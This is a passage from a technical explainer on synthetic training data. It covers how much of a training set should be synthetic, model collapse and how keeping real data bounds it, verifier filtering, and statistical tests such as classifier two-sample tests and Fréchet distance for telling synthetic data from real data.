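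Kang and colleagues also found that nearly every training set with synthetic text had a lower projected *E* than web text alone, which they count as evidence against model collapse. The evidence is weak because *E* describes a limit that no one can test. By the same projection, pure textbook text would end up ahead of web text, although it did worse in the actual runs.

Word counts showed that synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. Web text had word frequencies closest to those of the test text, but training on it did not give the lowest loss. As with the two generators on the line, a simple measure of distance from the real data was a poor guide to choosing a training set.

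Larger generators did not reliably write better training text. Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-weight Llama model were better than those from a 3-billion-weight one, but a 70-billion-weight model did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse for encyclopedia-style text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that results stopped improving at an even smaller size, about 1 billion weights. A generator probably needs little knowledge to rephrase a page, since the page supplies the facts.

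### How much of the training text should be synthetic

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 of their models to find the best share of synthetic data, and report that it settles near 30 per cent for rephrased text. This figure is approximate because the ten shares they list for this search include none between 20 and 50 per cent. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale.

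Two 2026 projects reached different conclusions. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, used generators to rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and FAQs. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes larger trials, in which the generator wrote new documents modelled on related web pages.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Best synthetic share |
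|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, rephrased text | 0.2–1 billion | 1–50 billion | about 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 60–80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | 1 trillion | about 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | 1 trillion | about 25% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues averaged 12 benchmarks, many of which ask questions. Training on tables raised the score on one reading test by 18.72 points over the best web collection, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. The researchers warn that some of the benefit may come from training text in the same format as the tests.

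The results of the trillion-token trials depended on how much web text was available. A developer who runs out of new web text has to repeat old text, and each repetition helps less, so synthetic text becomes more useful. The 25 per cent figure may also be too low, because the 6-billion-weight model was tested only with 0, 12.5 and 25 per cent synthetic text. Its best share was higher than the smaller model's, whereas Kang and colleagues' fits suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. Both trends come from too narrow a range of model sizes to settle the question.

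The exact share of rephrased text may not matter much. Niklaus and colleagues found that every share from 10 to 90 per cent beat the best web collection. Trinity's half-synthetic corpus falls within that range, though one production run can't show that another share would have been worse.

Niklaus and colleagues also tested synthetic text without web text. The table gives the average benchmark score. The web half of each mixture came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of pages rated highly for educational quality. Training on FineWeb-HQ alone gave a score of 11.82, and training on DCLM, the best web collection they tested, gave 13.77.

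| Format of synthetic text | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Each mixture did better than either of its ingredients alone, so models evidently learn somewhat different things from the two kinds of text. The paper concludes that web text remains essential, but the maths problems are an exception by this measure. Training on them alone gave a higher score than training on DCLM, and mixing in web text added only 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The maths problems still can't fully replace real text, because the generator made them from real pages and the model trained on them alone scored only 6.99 on HellaSwag.

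The same experiments support the suspicion about Kang and colleagues' unfiltered baseline. FineWeb pages with low ratings scored 8.83, three points less than those with high ratings. But rephrasing recovered some value from pages that a filter would discard. An equal mix of rephrased low-rated pages and unchanged high-rated ones scored 12.99, more than the high-rated pages alone, though some of that gain may come from the wider range of pages. Cosmopedia, a public collection of text that a model wrote from scratch, scored only 10.33, which fits the poor results for pure textbook text.

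Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a stricter limit in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on mixtures of real examples and the models' own unchecked output. Results were stable up to 20 per cent synthetic data and clearly worse from 30 per cent. The paper has errors that make its numbers hard to trust. It gives both 19.3 and 23.8 per cent for the same maths result, and its formula for a safe share yields about 15 per cent for a model whose limit is given elsewhere in the text as 23. The experiment is also weak evidence about pretraining on rephrased pages, because the main model solved only 24.1 per cent of maths problems before any synthetic training, so most of the solutions it wrote were presumably wrong.

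### Why rare knowledge depends on the amount of real text

In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) present a theory of mixing real and synthetic data but don't recommend a share of each. They rank pieces of knowledge from common to rare and assume that the piece at rank *i* appears with frequency proportional to *i*^−*β*, where *β* is greater than 1. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in the loss formula.) In their model, synthetic text follows the same pattern but contains nothing rarer than rank *k*, because generators tend to leave out unlikely words and facts.

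A piece of knowledge at rank *i* appears roughly once in every *i*^*β* examples. If the generator can produce only knowledge up to rank *k*, a training set needs about *k*^*β* examples to include all of it. Rarer knowledge appears only in the real part of the set. If that part is a fraction *π* of the whole, the model starts to learn the rarer knowledge only after about *k*^*β*/*π* examples. Between *k*^*β* and *k*^*β*/*π* examples, more data brings little improvement.

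Wang and colleagues tested this with photographs in 100 classes, setting *β* to 2, *k* to 70 and the real share to 6.25 per cent, which put the two points at 4,900 and 78,400 examples. Accuracy improved first on the common classes and much later on the rare ones, as the theory predicts. However, the "synthetic" images were photographs that a program had degraded, and the researchers didn't pretrain a language model to test the prediction.

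A set of 78,400 examples with a real share of 6.25 per cent contains 4,900 real ones, which equals *k*^*β*. So in this theory the number of real examples determines when a model learns rare knowledge, and the share matters only because synthetic examples replace real ones. A developer who adds synthetic text and keeps all the real text loses no rare knowledge.

### A worked case of model collapse

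The danger grows when each generator is trained on the output of the one before it. A simple example uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a neural network. We draw 100 numbers from the curve and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample's average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it. That variance tends to be slightly too small, on average 99 per cent of the true variance, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean.

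Now draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again and repeat. After *t* rounds, the expected variance as a fraction of the original is

(1 − 1/100)^*t*,

which is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds. Most chains do worse than this, because a few in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. The median is about 13 per cent. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance would remove the bias, but the median would still fall to about 36 per cent because the random errors multiply.

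Rare cases disappear fastest. In the original distribution, about 1 number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean doesn't change, only about 1 in 1.4 million lies that far out. In practice the mean also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds. For language models, the rare cases include whole languages. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little text online may be affected earlier and more severely than others.

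### Keeping the real data

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. Critics of this work most often object that it assumes each generation's output replaces all the earlier data, whereas developers usually keep what they have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that the error stays bounded if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead.

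The bell curve example shows why. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that, when all the data is kept, the expected loss of variance equals the variance of the fitted mean around the true mean. With 100 real samples, the first fit contributes 1/100 of the original variance to this loss. If each round adds 100 new numbers to the pool, the second batch makes up half of the pool when it is added and the third batch makes up one third, so they contribute at most 1/400 and 1/900. The total loss never exceeds 1.65 per cent of the original variance, however many rounds follow. For batches of any size, Turgeman and Tirer prove a slightly looser limit. With *n* real samples, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*n* of the true value, or 98 per cent for 100 samples.

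Keeping old data prevents the collapse, but without new real data, the fit never gets better than the original 100 numbers allow. Turgeman and Tirer show that any fixed share of real data in each new batch eventually brings the fit to the true distribution, even if nobody knows which samples are real.

The error can fall very slowly when most of each batch is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, and doubling the data halves the squared error. When 90 per cent is synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In simulations with a million samples, where 90 to 95 per cent of each batch was synthetic, identifying and discarding the synthetic samples helped about as much as having a thousand times more data.

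Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on pooled real and generated photographs. When every round included some new real images, the generator's quality score stayed better than at the start. Without new real images, the score never improved, but it didn't collapse. When the share of synthetic images was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

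### The dispute over mixtures

Other researchers are less optimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that training data that is just 0.1 per cent synthetic can stop a model from improving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This is too strong as a general rule, since Niklaus and colleagues saw gains at every share of synthetic data they tried.

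The disagreement is partly about the word "collapse", which researchers use for a model that becomes useless, a loss of variety, or an error that stops falling before it reaches the level possible with real data. A chain that keeps its first 100 numbers and adds only synthetic ones has collapsed in the third sense but not the first.

The results also depend on whether the generator improves. Suppose 30 per cent of every batch comes from a fixed generator whose mean is too high by 1. The average of the pool will be too high by 0.3, no matter how much data the developer collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the developer refits the generator to the growing pool in every round, so its error shrinks. A small, constant share of synthetic data can therefore cause lasting harm when the generator is fixed, but not when it is refitted in this way.

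*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) tested language models trained on mixtures in which 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the text came from DistilGPT-2, a small and weak generator. Their loss stayed higher than with real text alone, especially at the larger shares. Using the synthetic text only in a first stage, followed by real text, can reduce this lasting error. With high-quality synthetic text in the first stage, models did better than with real text alone, and larger amounts of synthetic text improved them further. *From Fake to Real* also recommends training on synthetic data before real data for images, though for a different reason.

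Kang and colleagues' mixtures probably helped because Mistral-7B writes far better than DistilGPT-2 and worked from real pages. The researchers interpret the poor results for textbooks as matching predictions about model collapse. But their models were trained on a single generation of synthetic text, so a narrow choice of subjects or an unfamiliar style would explain those results equally well.

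### Checking answers with a program

A program that can recognise wrong answers gives the training process information from outside the generator, as new real data would. Du and colleagues describe STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning for maths problems and then trains only on the solutions that reach the correct answer.

Suppose the model solves a fraction *p* of the problems, and the check accepts every correct solution and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

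*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

Du and colleagues' main model solved 24.1 per cent of its maths problems. If it solved new problems at the same rate and a check on the solutions let through 2 per cent of the wrong ones, 94 per cent of the accepted solutions would be correct. Wrong solutions would then make up about 2 per cent of a training set that is 30 per cent synthetic, compared with 23 per cent without the check. Du and colleagues deliberately left out such a check, so their 20 per cent limit doesn't apply to data that has passed one.

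The same check is much less useful on hard problems. If the model solves 1 per cent of them, only a third of the accepted solutions are correct, because so many more of the solutions being checked are wrong. A check on the final answer accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and test cases accept code that works only on those cases.

Filtering also changes which problems end up in the training set. A model might solve easy problems 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 10 per cent of the time. If it attempts equal numbers of each, once per problem, 90 per cent of the accepted solutions are to easy problems. If the model trains on these and repeats the process, the hard problems stay rare, even though every solution may be correct. The developer can instead allow 20 attempts at each problem and keep one correct solution. About 88 per cent of the hard problems then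 have a solution in the training set, so the two kinds are almost balanced.

A check for correctness can't detect a lack of variety. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 maths texts from each of two generators of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen 3's texts had a clearly marked problem and solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. A program that checked for completeness would have rated Qwen 3's texts higher. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better, averaging 16.55 across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for models trained on Qwen 3's.

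The researchers blame what they call template collapse, in which a generator follows its instructions so uniformly that its texts become repetitive. In the sample of 1,000 texts, 115 of Qwen 3's began with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Variety may not be the whole explanation, because SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically to rewrite text. Across generators, rigid formatting was only weakly linked to lower scores, with a correlation of −0.29. *BeyondWeb* also reports that using varied methods to generate text matters more as training sets grow to trillions of tokens.

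Style and hidden traits can also pass a check. In the experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher's preference for an animal went undetected because every list of numbers was correctly formatted. Repetition is easier to catch, because a developer can count how many texts start the same way. In a larger sample of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem".

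## Measuring whether a model can tell synthetic data from real data

Counting how many texts start the same way catches one kind of repetition, but only if someone thinks to do it. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts on its responsible use. The builders, who mostly worked with text, usually validated synthetic data by looking through it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One of them scrolled through each new dataset to check whether it made sense and followed the instructions.

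A few builders used other methods, such as asking doctors or other specialists to review the data, or training a model on a small synthetic set to see whether it helped. One used the generator's confidence in its own output, and admitted that this was circular. Several said that their companies cared more about producing data quickly than about checking it. The interviews took place in 2024 and covered only the United States, so practice elsewhere or since then may differ.

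Looking through the data catches some faults. One builder who wanted examples about many cultural identities found that all the responses were about tacos, because of a single stray example in the prompts. But narrowness is often harder to see. Some builders measured variety by counting duplicates, which would not reveal a problem like Ng's 10 cars.

### How well specialists do

Medical researchers test human inspection more formally by asking specialists to pick out the synthetic images in a mixed set. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a generator to turn standard MRI scans of pituitary tumours into a more specialised type of scan. Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of experience, each judged 75 real and 75 synthetic images. Their accuracy was 0.487 and 0.520, about the same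 as guessing. The counts in the paper's table give 0.493 and 0.527, a difference of one image per reader. Both readers called about four-fifths of the images of each kind real.

A reader who rarely answers "synthetic" may still be able to tell synthetic data from real data. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, one at a time. The radiologists recognised 92.4 per cent of the real images and 45.0 per cent of the synthetic ones. The average of the two rates, 68.7 per cent, is a fairer measure than their overall accuracy of 54.5 per cent, because four-fifths of the images were synthetic.

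Two general-purpose image generators made these X-rays, half from a text description and half by adding signs of disease to a healthy person's X-ray. The radiologists recognised 56.1 per cent of the images made from text as synthetic, and 34.0 per cent of the edited ones. The researchers then showed each radiologist the edited images they had missed, each beside a real X-ray. The radiologists picked out the synthetic image in 79.1 per cent of pairs for one generator and 84.4 per cent for the other, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The differences had been visible in the first test too, but the radiologists had not acted on them. Having seen the images before may also have helped a little.

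Results vary a lot between studies, even for chest X-rays. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists could answer that they didn't know, and when they did choose, they were right 50.4 per cent of the time, though they reached 80 per cent on one group of images. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 86 per cent of real X-rays and 74 per cent of synthetic ones, and were 96.7 per cent accurate when they voted as a group. In *DualDiT* (2026), three experts mistook 46 per cent of synthetic tissue scans for real and 42 per cent of real ones for synthetic.

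How easily people can spot synthetic images depends heavily on the generator. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues, 2025), 32 gastroenterologists sorted 24 images into real photographs, real photographs altered by software, and synthetic images. The doctors recognised every image from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, as synthetic, but only 22.7 per cent of those from a diffusion model. Senior doctors did no better than residents.

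Clinicians were 61.2 per cent accurate in a choice between three answers, where guessing gives 33 per cent, so the paper understates their performance when it concludes that they do only slightly better than chance. They accepted 38 per cent of the diffusion images as untouched photographs, compared with 71 per cent of the real ones, and labelled another 39 per cent of the diffusion images "altered". However, the test used only four images from each generator.

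### The two-sample classifier test

People can miss cues that a model uses, so a developer can train a classifier to tell synthetic examples from real ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the statistics in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing on new examples, so higher accuracy is evidence that the sets differ.

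1. Match the two sets in everything that isn't under test. Each label should make up the same share of both, and all files should have the same format, size and cropping.
2. Split the examples into a training part and a test part. Related examples, such as two scans of one patient or an original and its edited copy, belong in the same part.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to predict whether each example is real or synthetic.
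4. Measure its accuracy or AUROC on the second part, and work out the margin of error.
5. Find out what the classifier used.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the real X-rays were JPEGs and the synthetic ones were PNGs, a lossless format. That probably made no difference to the radiologists, but a classifier could have separated the sets by compression alone, as detectors trained on GenImage did. To prevent this, the developer would have to compress the synthetic images in the same way as the real ones. Converting everything to PNG would not work, because the real images would keep their JPEG compression marks.

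For the fourth step, if the sets are the same, each of the *n* test answers is like a coin toss, so accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). With 1,000 test examples, this is 1.6 percentage points, and accuracy above 52.6 per cent would occur by luck one time in twenty.

A test can also be too small to reveal a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + *ε*, the chance of getting a significant result is about

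Φ[(*ε*√*n* − 0.82) / √(¼ − *ε*²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and 0.82 corresponds to a false alarm rate of one in twenty. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55 per cent would produce a significant result 94 per cent of the time with 1,000 test examples, but only 26 per cent of the time with 100. The same formula applies to people. With 150 images, as in the pituitary study, a reader with a true accuracy of 55 per cent would pass for a guesser about two times in three.

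Using more examples for testing makes the result more precise but leaves fewer for training. Simple classifiers need less training data but miss complicated differences. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. It also calls accuracy a crude statistic because it only counts right and wrong answers. AUROC is less crude because it uses the order of the classifier's scores. If the classifier is guessing, the standard deviation of its AUROC is about 1/√(6*m*), where *m* is the number of test examples of each kind.

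Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest finding out what separates the sets by looking at the examples the classifier was most confident about or the features it weighted most heavily. The developer can also remove a suspected difference from both sets and retrain the classifier. If cropping the borders lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, the difference was in the borders, and the developer can probably fix it without changing the generator.

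To check the method, the developer can run the classifier again on two random halves of the real data. It should do no better than guessing, and if it does better, the split has probably leaked information. The developer can also add a known fault, such as a faint checkerboard, to some real images to see whether the classifier finds it.

Researchers often report the result as the proxy distance 2(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the classifier's held-out error. This distance estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. An error of 0.01 gives a distance of 1.96, while the radiologists' average error of 31.3 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study would give 0.75. The distance depends on the classifier as well as the data, so a better classifier trained on the same images would give a larger distance.

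### A test with 5,000 chest X-rays

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, used the test to check their image generator for artefacts. It redraws a chest X-ray as it might look if the patient belonged to a different racial group, so that researchers can see whether a diagnostic model changes its answer. Artefacts in the redrawn images could also change the answer, which would make the results misleading.

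For each combination of original and target group, the researchers took 2,500 real and 2,500 synthetic X-rays of the target group. They used only healthy patients so that signs of disease couldn't distinguish the two sets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50, on 80 per cent of the images, used 10 per cent to monitor training and tested it on the remaining 10 per cent.

The AUROC was 0.51 or 0.52 when the generator redrew an X-ray without changing the group, and between 0.54 and 0.58 when it changed the group. The researchers conclude that the generator adds no systematic artefacts, and they attribute the higher values to remaining signs of the original group.

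With about 250 test images of each kind, the standard deviation for a guessing classifier is 0.026, so 0.51 and 0.52 are consistent with guessing. The highest of the other figures, 0.58, is about three standard deviations above 0.5, and all six are above 0.5. The network could therefore detect the converted images slightly better than chance. If a developer filled one class of a training set with such images, they would carry a weak cue to that class, whether the cue came from an artefact or from the images' original group.

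In the same study, the same type of network, trained on the same number of images, separated real X-rays of different racial groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, which human experts can't do. So an inability to find hidden differences doesn't explain the low scores. The network may still have missed very fine traces, because networks pretrained on ImageNet usually work with images shrunk to about 224 pixels on each side, which can erase fine detail. A repeat at full resolution would be more convincing.

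The random split is another possible weakness. If some synthetic images were redrawn versions of X-rays in the real set, the split could put an original in the training part and its copy in the test part. A network that had memorised the original as "real" would tend to classify the copy as real too, making the AUROC too low.

Other synthetic medical images have been much easier to tell from real ones. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a classifier by Abbasi and colleagues that separated generated from real pictures of skin lesions with 99.82 per cent accuracy, equivalent to a proxy distance of 1.99. Odunlami and colleagues' classifier did almost as well on recreated ImageNet photographs. According to the review, results from such controlled datasets may not hold when images are resized or compressed, or when they come from a new generator.

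### Scores computed from a network's features

Training a classifier for every candidate dataset takes time, so developers often use ready-made scores. They run the real and synthetic images through an existing network, record the numbers it computes for each image (the image's features), and compare the two sets of numbers.

The Fréchet distance compares their averages and spread. It is

|*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₛ|² + Tr[*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ₛ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ₛ)^½],

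where *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₛ are the average features of the real and synthetic images, *Σ*ᵣ and *Σ*ₛ are their covariance matrices (which record how the features vary together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The Fréchet Inception Distance that Wimmer and colleagues used is this formula with features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet.

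Density and coverage look at individual examples. Draw a ball around each real example, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Then

density = (number of times a synthetic example falls in a ball) / (*k* × number of synthetic examples),

coverage = (number of balls with at least one synthetic example) / (number of real examples).

Density can exceed 1 because it counts a synthetic example once for every ball the example falls in, whereas coverage can't exceed 1 because it counts each ball at most once, however many synthetic examples the ball contains.

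In this illustration, ten real examples have the values 1 through 10 and *k* is 1, so each ball reaches 1 unit in both directions. The table compares three synthetic sets of ten values.

| Synthetic values | Fréchet distance | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3, 2.3, 3.3, ... 10.3 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 100% |
| All 5.5 | 8.25 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Five at 2.63 and five at 8.37 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 40% |

In the second set, every value falls in the balls around 5 and 6, so density is high even though eight of the ten real examples have nothing near them. A generator that keeps producing one typical picture of a goldfish has this flaw. The third set has the same average and standard deviation as the real values, so its Fréchet distance is zero, but it has nothing near six of the ten real examples. Of the three scores, only coverage shows how much each set misses.

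### What the feature network can see

The first set has the best coverage, yet a classifier could separate it from the real values perfectly, because every synthetic value ends in .3. Whether a score reflects this depends on the features. If the feature network rounds each value to the nearest whole number, the real and synthetic features are identical, so the Fréchet distance is zero and coverage is 100 per cent. If the network instead keeps only the part after the decimal point, the real features for the same data are all 0 and the synthetic ones all 0.3, so coverage is zero.

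Feature networks used in practice are also insensitive to some differences between images. *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* searched for the real scan most similar to each synthetic one, using the features of a network trained to make predictions from real scans. Such features change little when an image is slightly shifted or rotated, which helps in a search for near-copies. But for the same reason, they would not reveal that a generator had put every patient in exactly the same position.

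Wang and colleagues' results show both the uses and the limits of Inception's features. They computed the Fréchet distance from 320 real X-rays for each generator and method. The last row shows how often radiologists called real X-rays synthetic and the average distance between two halves of the real set.

| X-rays | Called synthetic by radiologists | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2, edited from a healthy X-ray | 30.2% | 53.4 |
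| gemini-3-pro-image-preview, edited from a healthy X-ray | 37.8% | 104.8 |
| gpt-image-2, text only | 48.7% | 118.2 |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview, text only | 63.5% | 143.5 |
| Real | 7.6% | 43.4 |

The distance ranked the four synthetic sets in the same order as the radiologists did, but the two rankings partly disagreed when the images were grouped by disease. The radiologists recognised synthetic X-rays of a collapsed lung most often, in 55.2 per cent of cases, compared with 39.1 to 44.5 per cent for the other three conditions. Yet the collapsed-lung images had the lowest distance of the four conditions with both generators and both methods. The researchers think the generators struggled with the thin line at the edge of the lung. Inception was trained on everyday photographs, so it may hardly respond to such a line. Alternatively, real X-rays of collapsed lungs may vary less, which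 would lower the distance for reasons unrelated to the generator.

The distance between two halves of the real set was 43.4, but it should be close to zero because both halves come from the same source. The 160 images in each half are far too few to estimate how the 2,048 features that Inception normally provides vary together. The distances for single diseases, based on 80 images of each kind, were all higher than the distance for the same generator and method with the diseases combined. The synthetic sets in the table had 320 images each, and two real sets of that size would probably be closer than 43.4. The best synthetic set is therefore probably further from the real X-rays than the comparison suggests.

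Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Ma and colleagues report distances of 21.79 and 25.89 for their two collections of X-rays, but those figures don't show that their generator is better than those in other studies, because the result also depends on how many images were used and how they were prepared. Wang and colleagues caution that a low distance means images are similar in feature space, not that an image is medically correct. A low distance doesn't guarantee useful training data either, as Palette's security labels showed.

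### Constructed and real conversations

Chatbot developers can run the same test on text. Many of the builders in Kapania and colleagues' study had one language model play the user in conversations with another. Such conversations can differ from real ones in ways that are easy to overlook. One builder noted that an ordinary user is unlikely to ask outright how to make a bomb, and that real requests tend to raise subtler problems, such as bias at work.

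To test whether a classifier can tell constructed conversations from real ones, a developer would collect both kinds on the same subjects, in the same languages and of similar length. The same chatbot should write the replies in both sets, or the classifier may learn to recognise the chatbot instead of the simulated user. Many constructed conversations come from a few templates, so all those from one template should go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier can score well by memorising templates, and the result won't show whether it would recognise conversations from a new template.

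The developer can also ask a language model how likely each conversation is to be synthetic, and compute the AUROC from its answers. The model may react to differences that don't show up in its answers, so it also helps to train a small classifier on its internal activations.

Sometimes a single word is enough to tell most synthetic texts from real ones. About three-quarters of Qwen 3's maths texts began with "Problem". If almost no real maths texts do, a rule that checks only the first word would reach an AUROC of about 0.88. The developer could delete the word and run the test again to see what else separates the texts.

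### What detection cannot settle

A classifier can find a difference between synthetic and real data that doesn't harm the trained model, as with SynthSeg's random grey images. In one audit, the models did not use a trace that a classifier had detected. A high AUROC is therefore a reason to investigate a dataset, but rejecting the data on that basis alone could discard useful examples.

A low AUROC can also be misleading, because a weak classifier may miss a difference that matters. In the experiments on subliminal learning, number lists that a classifier could barely tell apart still passed on a teacher's preference. Ma and colleagues compared two classifiers that predicted a patient's race from the same set of their generator's internal numbers. A simple linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on one collection of X-rays and 0.79 on the other, while a small neural network had 0.89 and 0.82.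 After the researchers tried to remove the information about race, the linear classifier's AUROC fell to 0.50 and 0.51, but the neural network's was still 0.52 and 0.55.

Even the best possible classifier gets a low score if the fault is rare. Suppose a generator leaves out 2 per cent of real cases, perhaps all the patients with a particular disease, and reproduces the rest exactly. A classifier can recognise the missing cases as real but has to guess about everything else, so its AUROC is 0.51. Ma and colleagues interpreted some results with that same score as chance.

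The AUROC for a whole dataset can also miss an artefact that appears in only one class. If 1 per cent of the synthetic images show a rare disease, and only those images have an obvious artefact, the overall AUROC is about 0.505, which no test of ordinary size could distinguish from guessing. A separate test on images of that disease would give an AUROC close to 1, but the developer would need enough real images of the disease to run it.

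## Testing which cues a model has learned from synthetic data

A two-sample classifier test examines only the data. To find out which cues a model has learned from that data, a developer has to train the model and test it, preferably alongside one trained on real data.

### The four-way comparison

The developer trains one model on real data and another on the same amount of synthetic data, then tests each on new examples of both kinds. The pattern in the four resulting scores can indicate what is wrong with the synthetic data.

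The table gives calculated accuracy, in per cent, for a simple case with two classes. A visible cue matches the label 90 per cent of the time, each model learns the best rule for its training set, and a model guesses on any kind of case that was not in its training set.

| Fault in the synthetic data | Trained on real, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on synthetic | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained on synthetic, tested on synthetic |
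|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A generator trace matches the label 99% of the time | 90 | 90 | 50 | 99 |
| A fifth of real cases are missing | 90 | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| One kind of case, a fifth of the data, always has the wrong label | 90 | 74 | 74 | 90 |
| A random fifth of the labels are wrong | 90 | 74 | 90 | 74 |
| Half the synthetic cases are unlike any real one | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |

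Only the score for training on synthetic data and testing on real data shows whether the synthetic data is useful. The other three scores help explain that result. If that score is low but a model trained on real data does well on the synthetic images, the images evidently show what they should, and the likely faults are a trace left by the generator or missing cases. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports this pattern for images from Qwen-Image. If the model trained on real data also does badly on the synthetic images, wrong labels are more likely. If its score on them is the only low one, the synthetic data may just be more varied than the real data, as in domain randomisation, and need no repair.

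Actual datasets often have several of these faults, so the patterns are only a guide. Synthetic images can also be easier to classify than real ones, which raises the last score without any trace.

The comparison can miss a shortcut that arises only when the developer mixes the two kinds of data, as it did in Wimmer and colleagues' test with security labels. A developer who plans to train on a mixture therefore needs to test a model trained on that mixture.

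Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this kind of comparison with a watermark instead of a generator trace. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. In one version of the photographs, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in the last, none did. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 25 networks.

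| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

If the researchers had tested each network only on photographs like its training set, the networks that learned the shortcut would have looked best, with an AUROC of 0.92. Their AUROC fell less on photographs without watermarks than on photographs where watermarks appeared at random. This is probably because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the images, and a cue that is the same in every image hardly changes the ranking. Real images all lack the generator's trace, so AUROC on real images can understate the harm from a trace. A developer should also check accuracy, because the model's cut-off between the classes may be in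 the wrong place.

### Protecting the real test set

If the generator learned from the real test images, the model may train on near-copies of them and score too high, as may have happened in the bone marrow study. The same can happen if someone writes prompts by describing the test images.

Choosing generator settings by their test scores also inflates the final score. Suppose a developer tries ten settings, and each produces a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. With 1,000 test images, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the ten scores about 2 points above its true accuracy on average. With 100 test images, the gap is about 6 points. It is smaller if the models tend to get the same images wrong. To avoid this inflation, the developer needs separate sets of real images for building the generator, choosing settings and measuring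 the final result.

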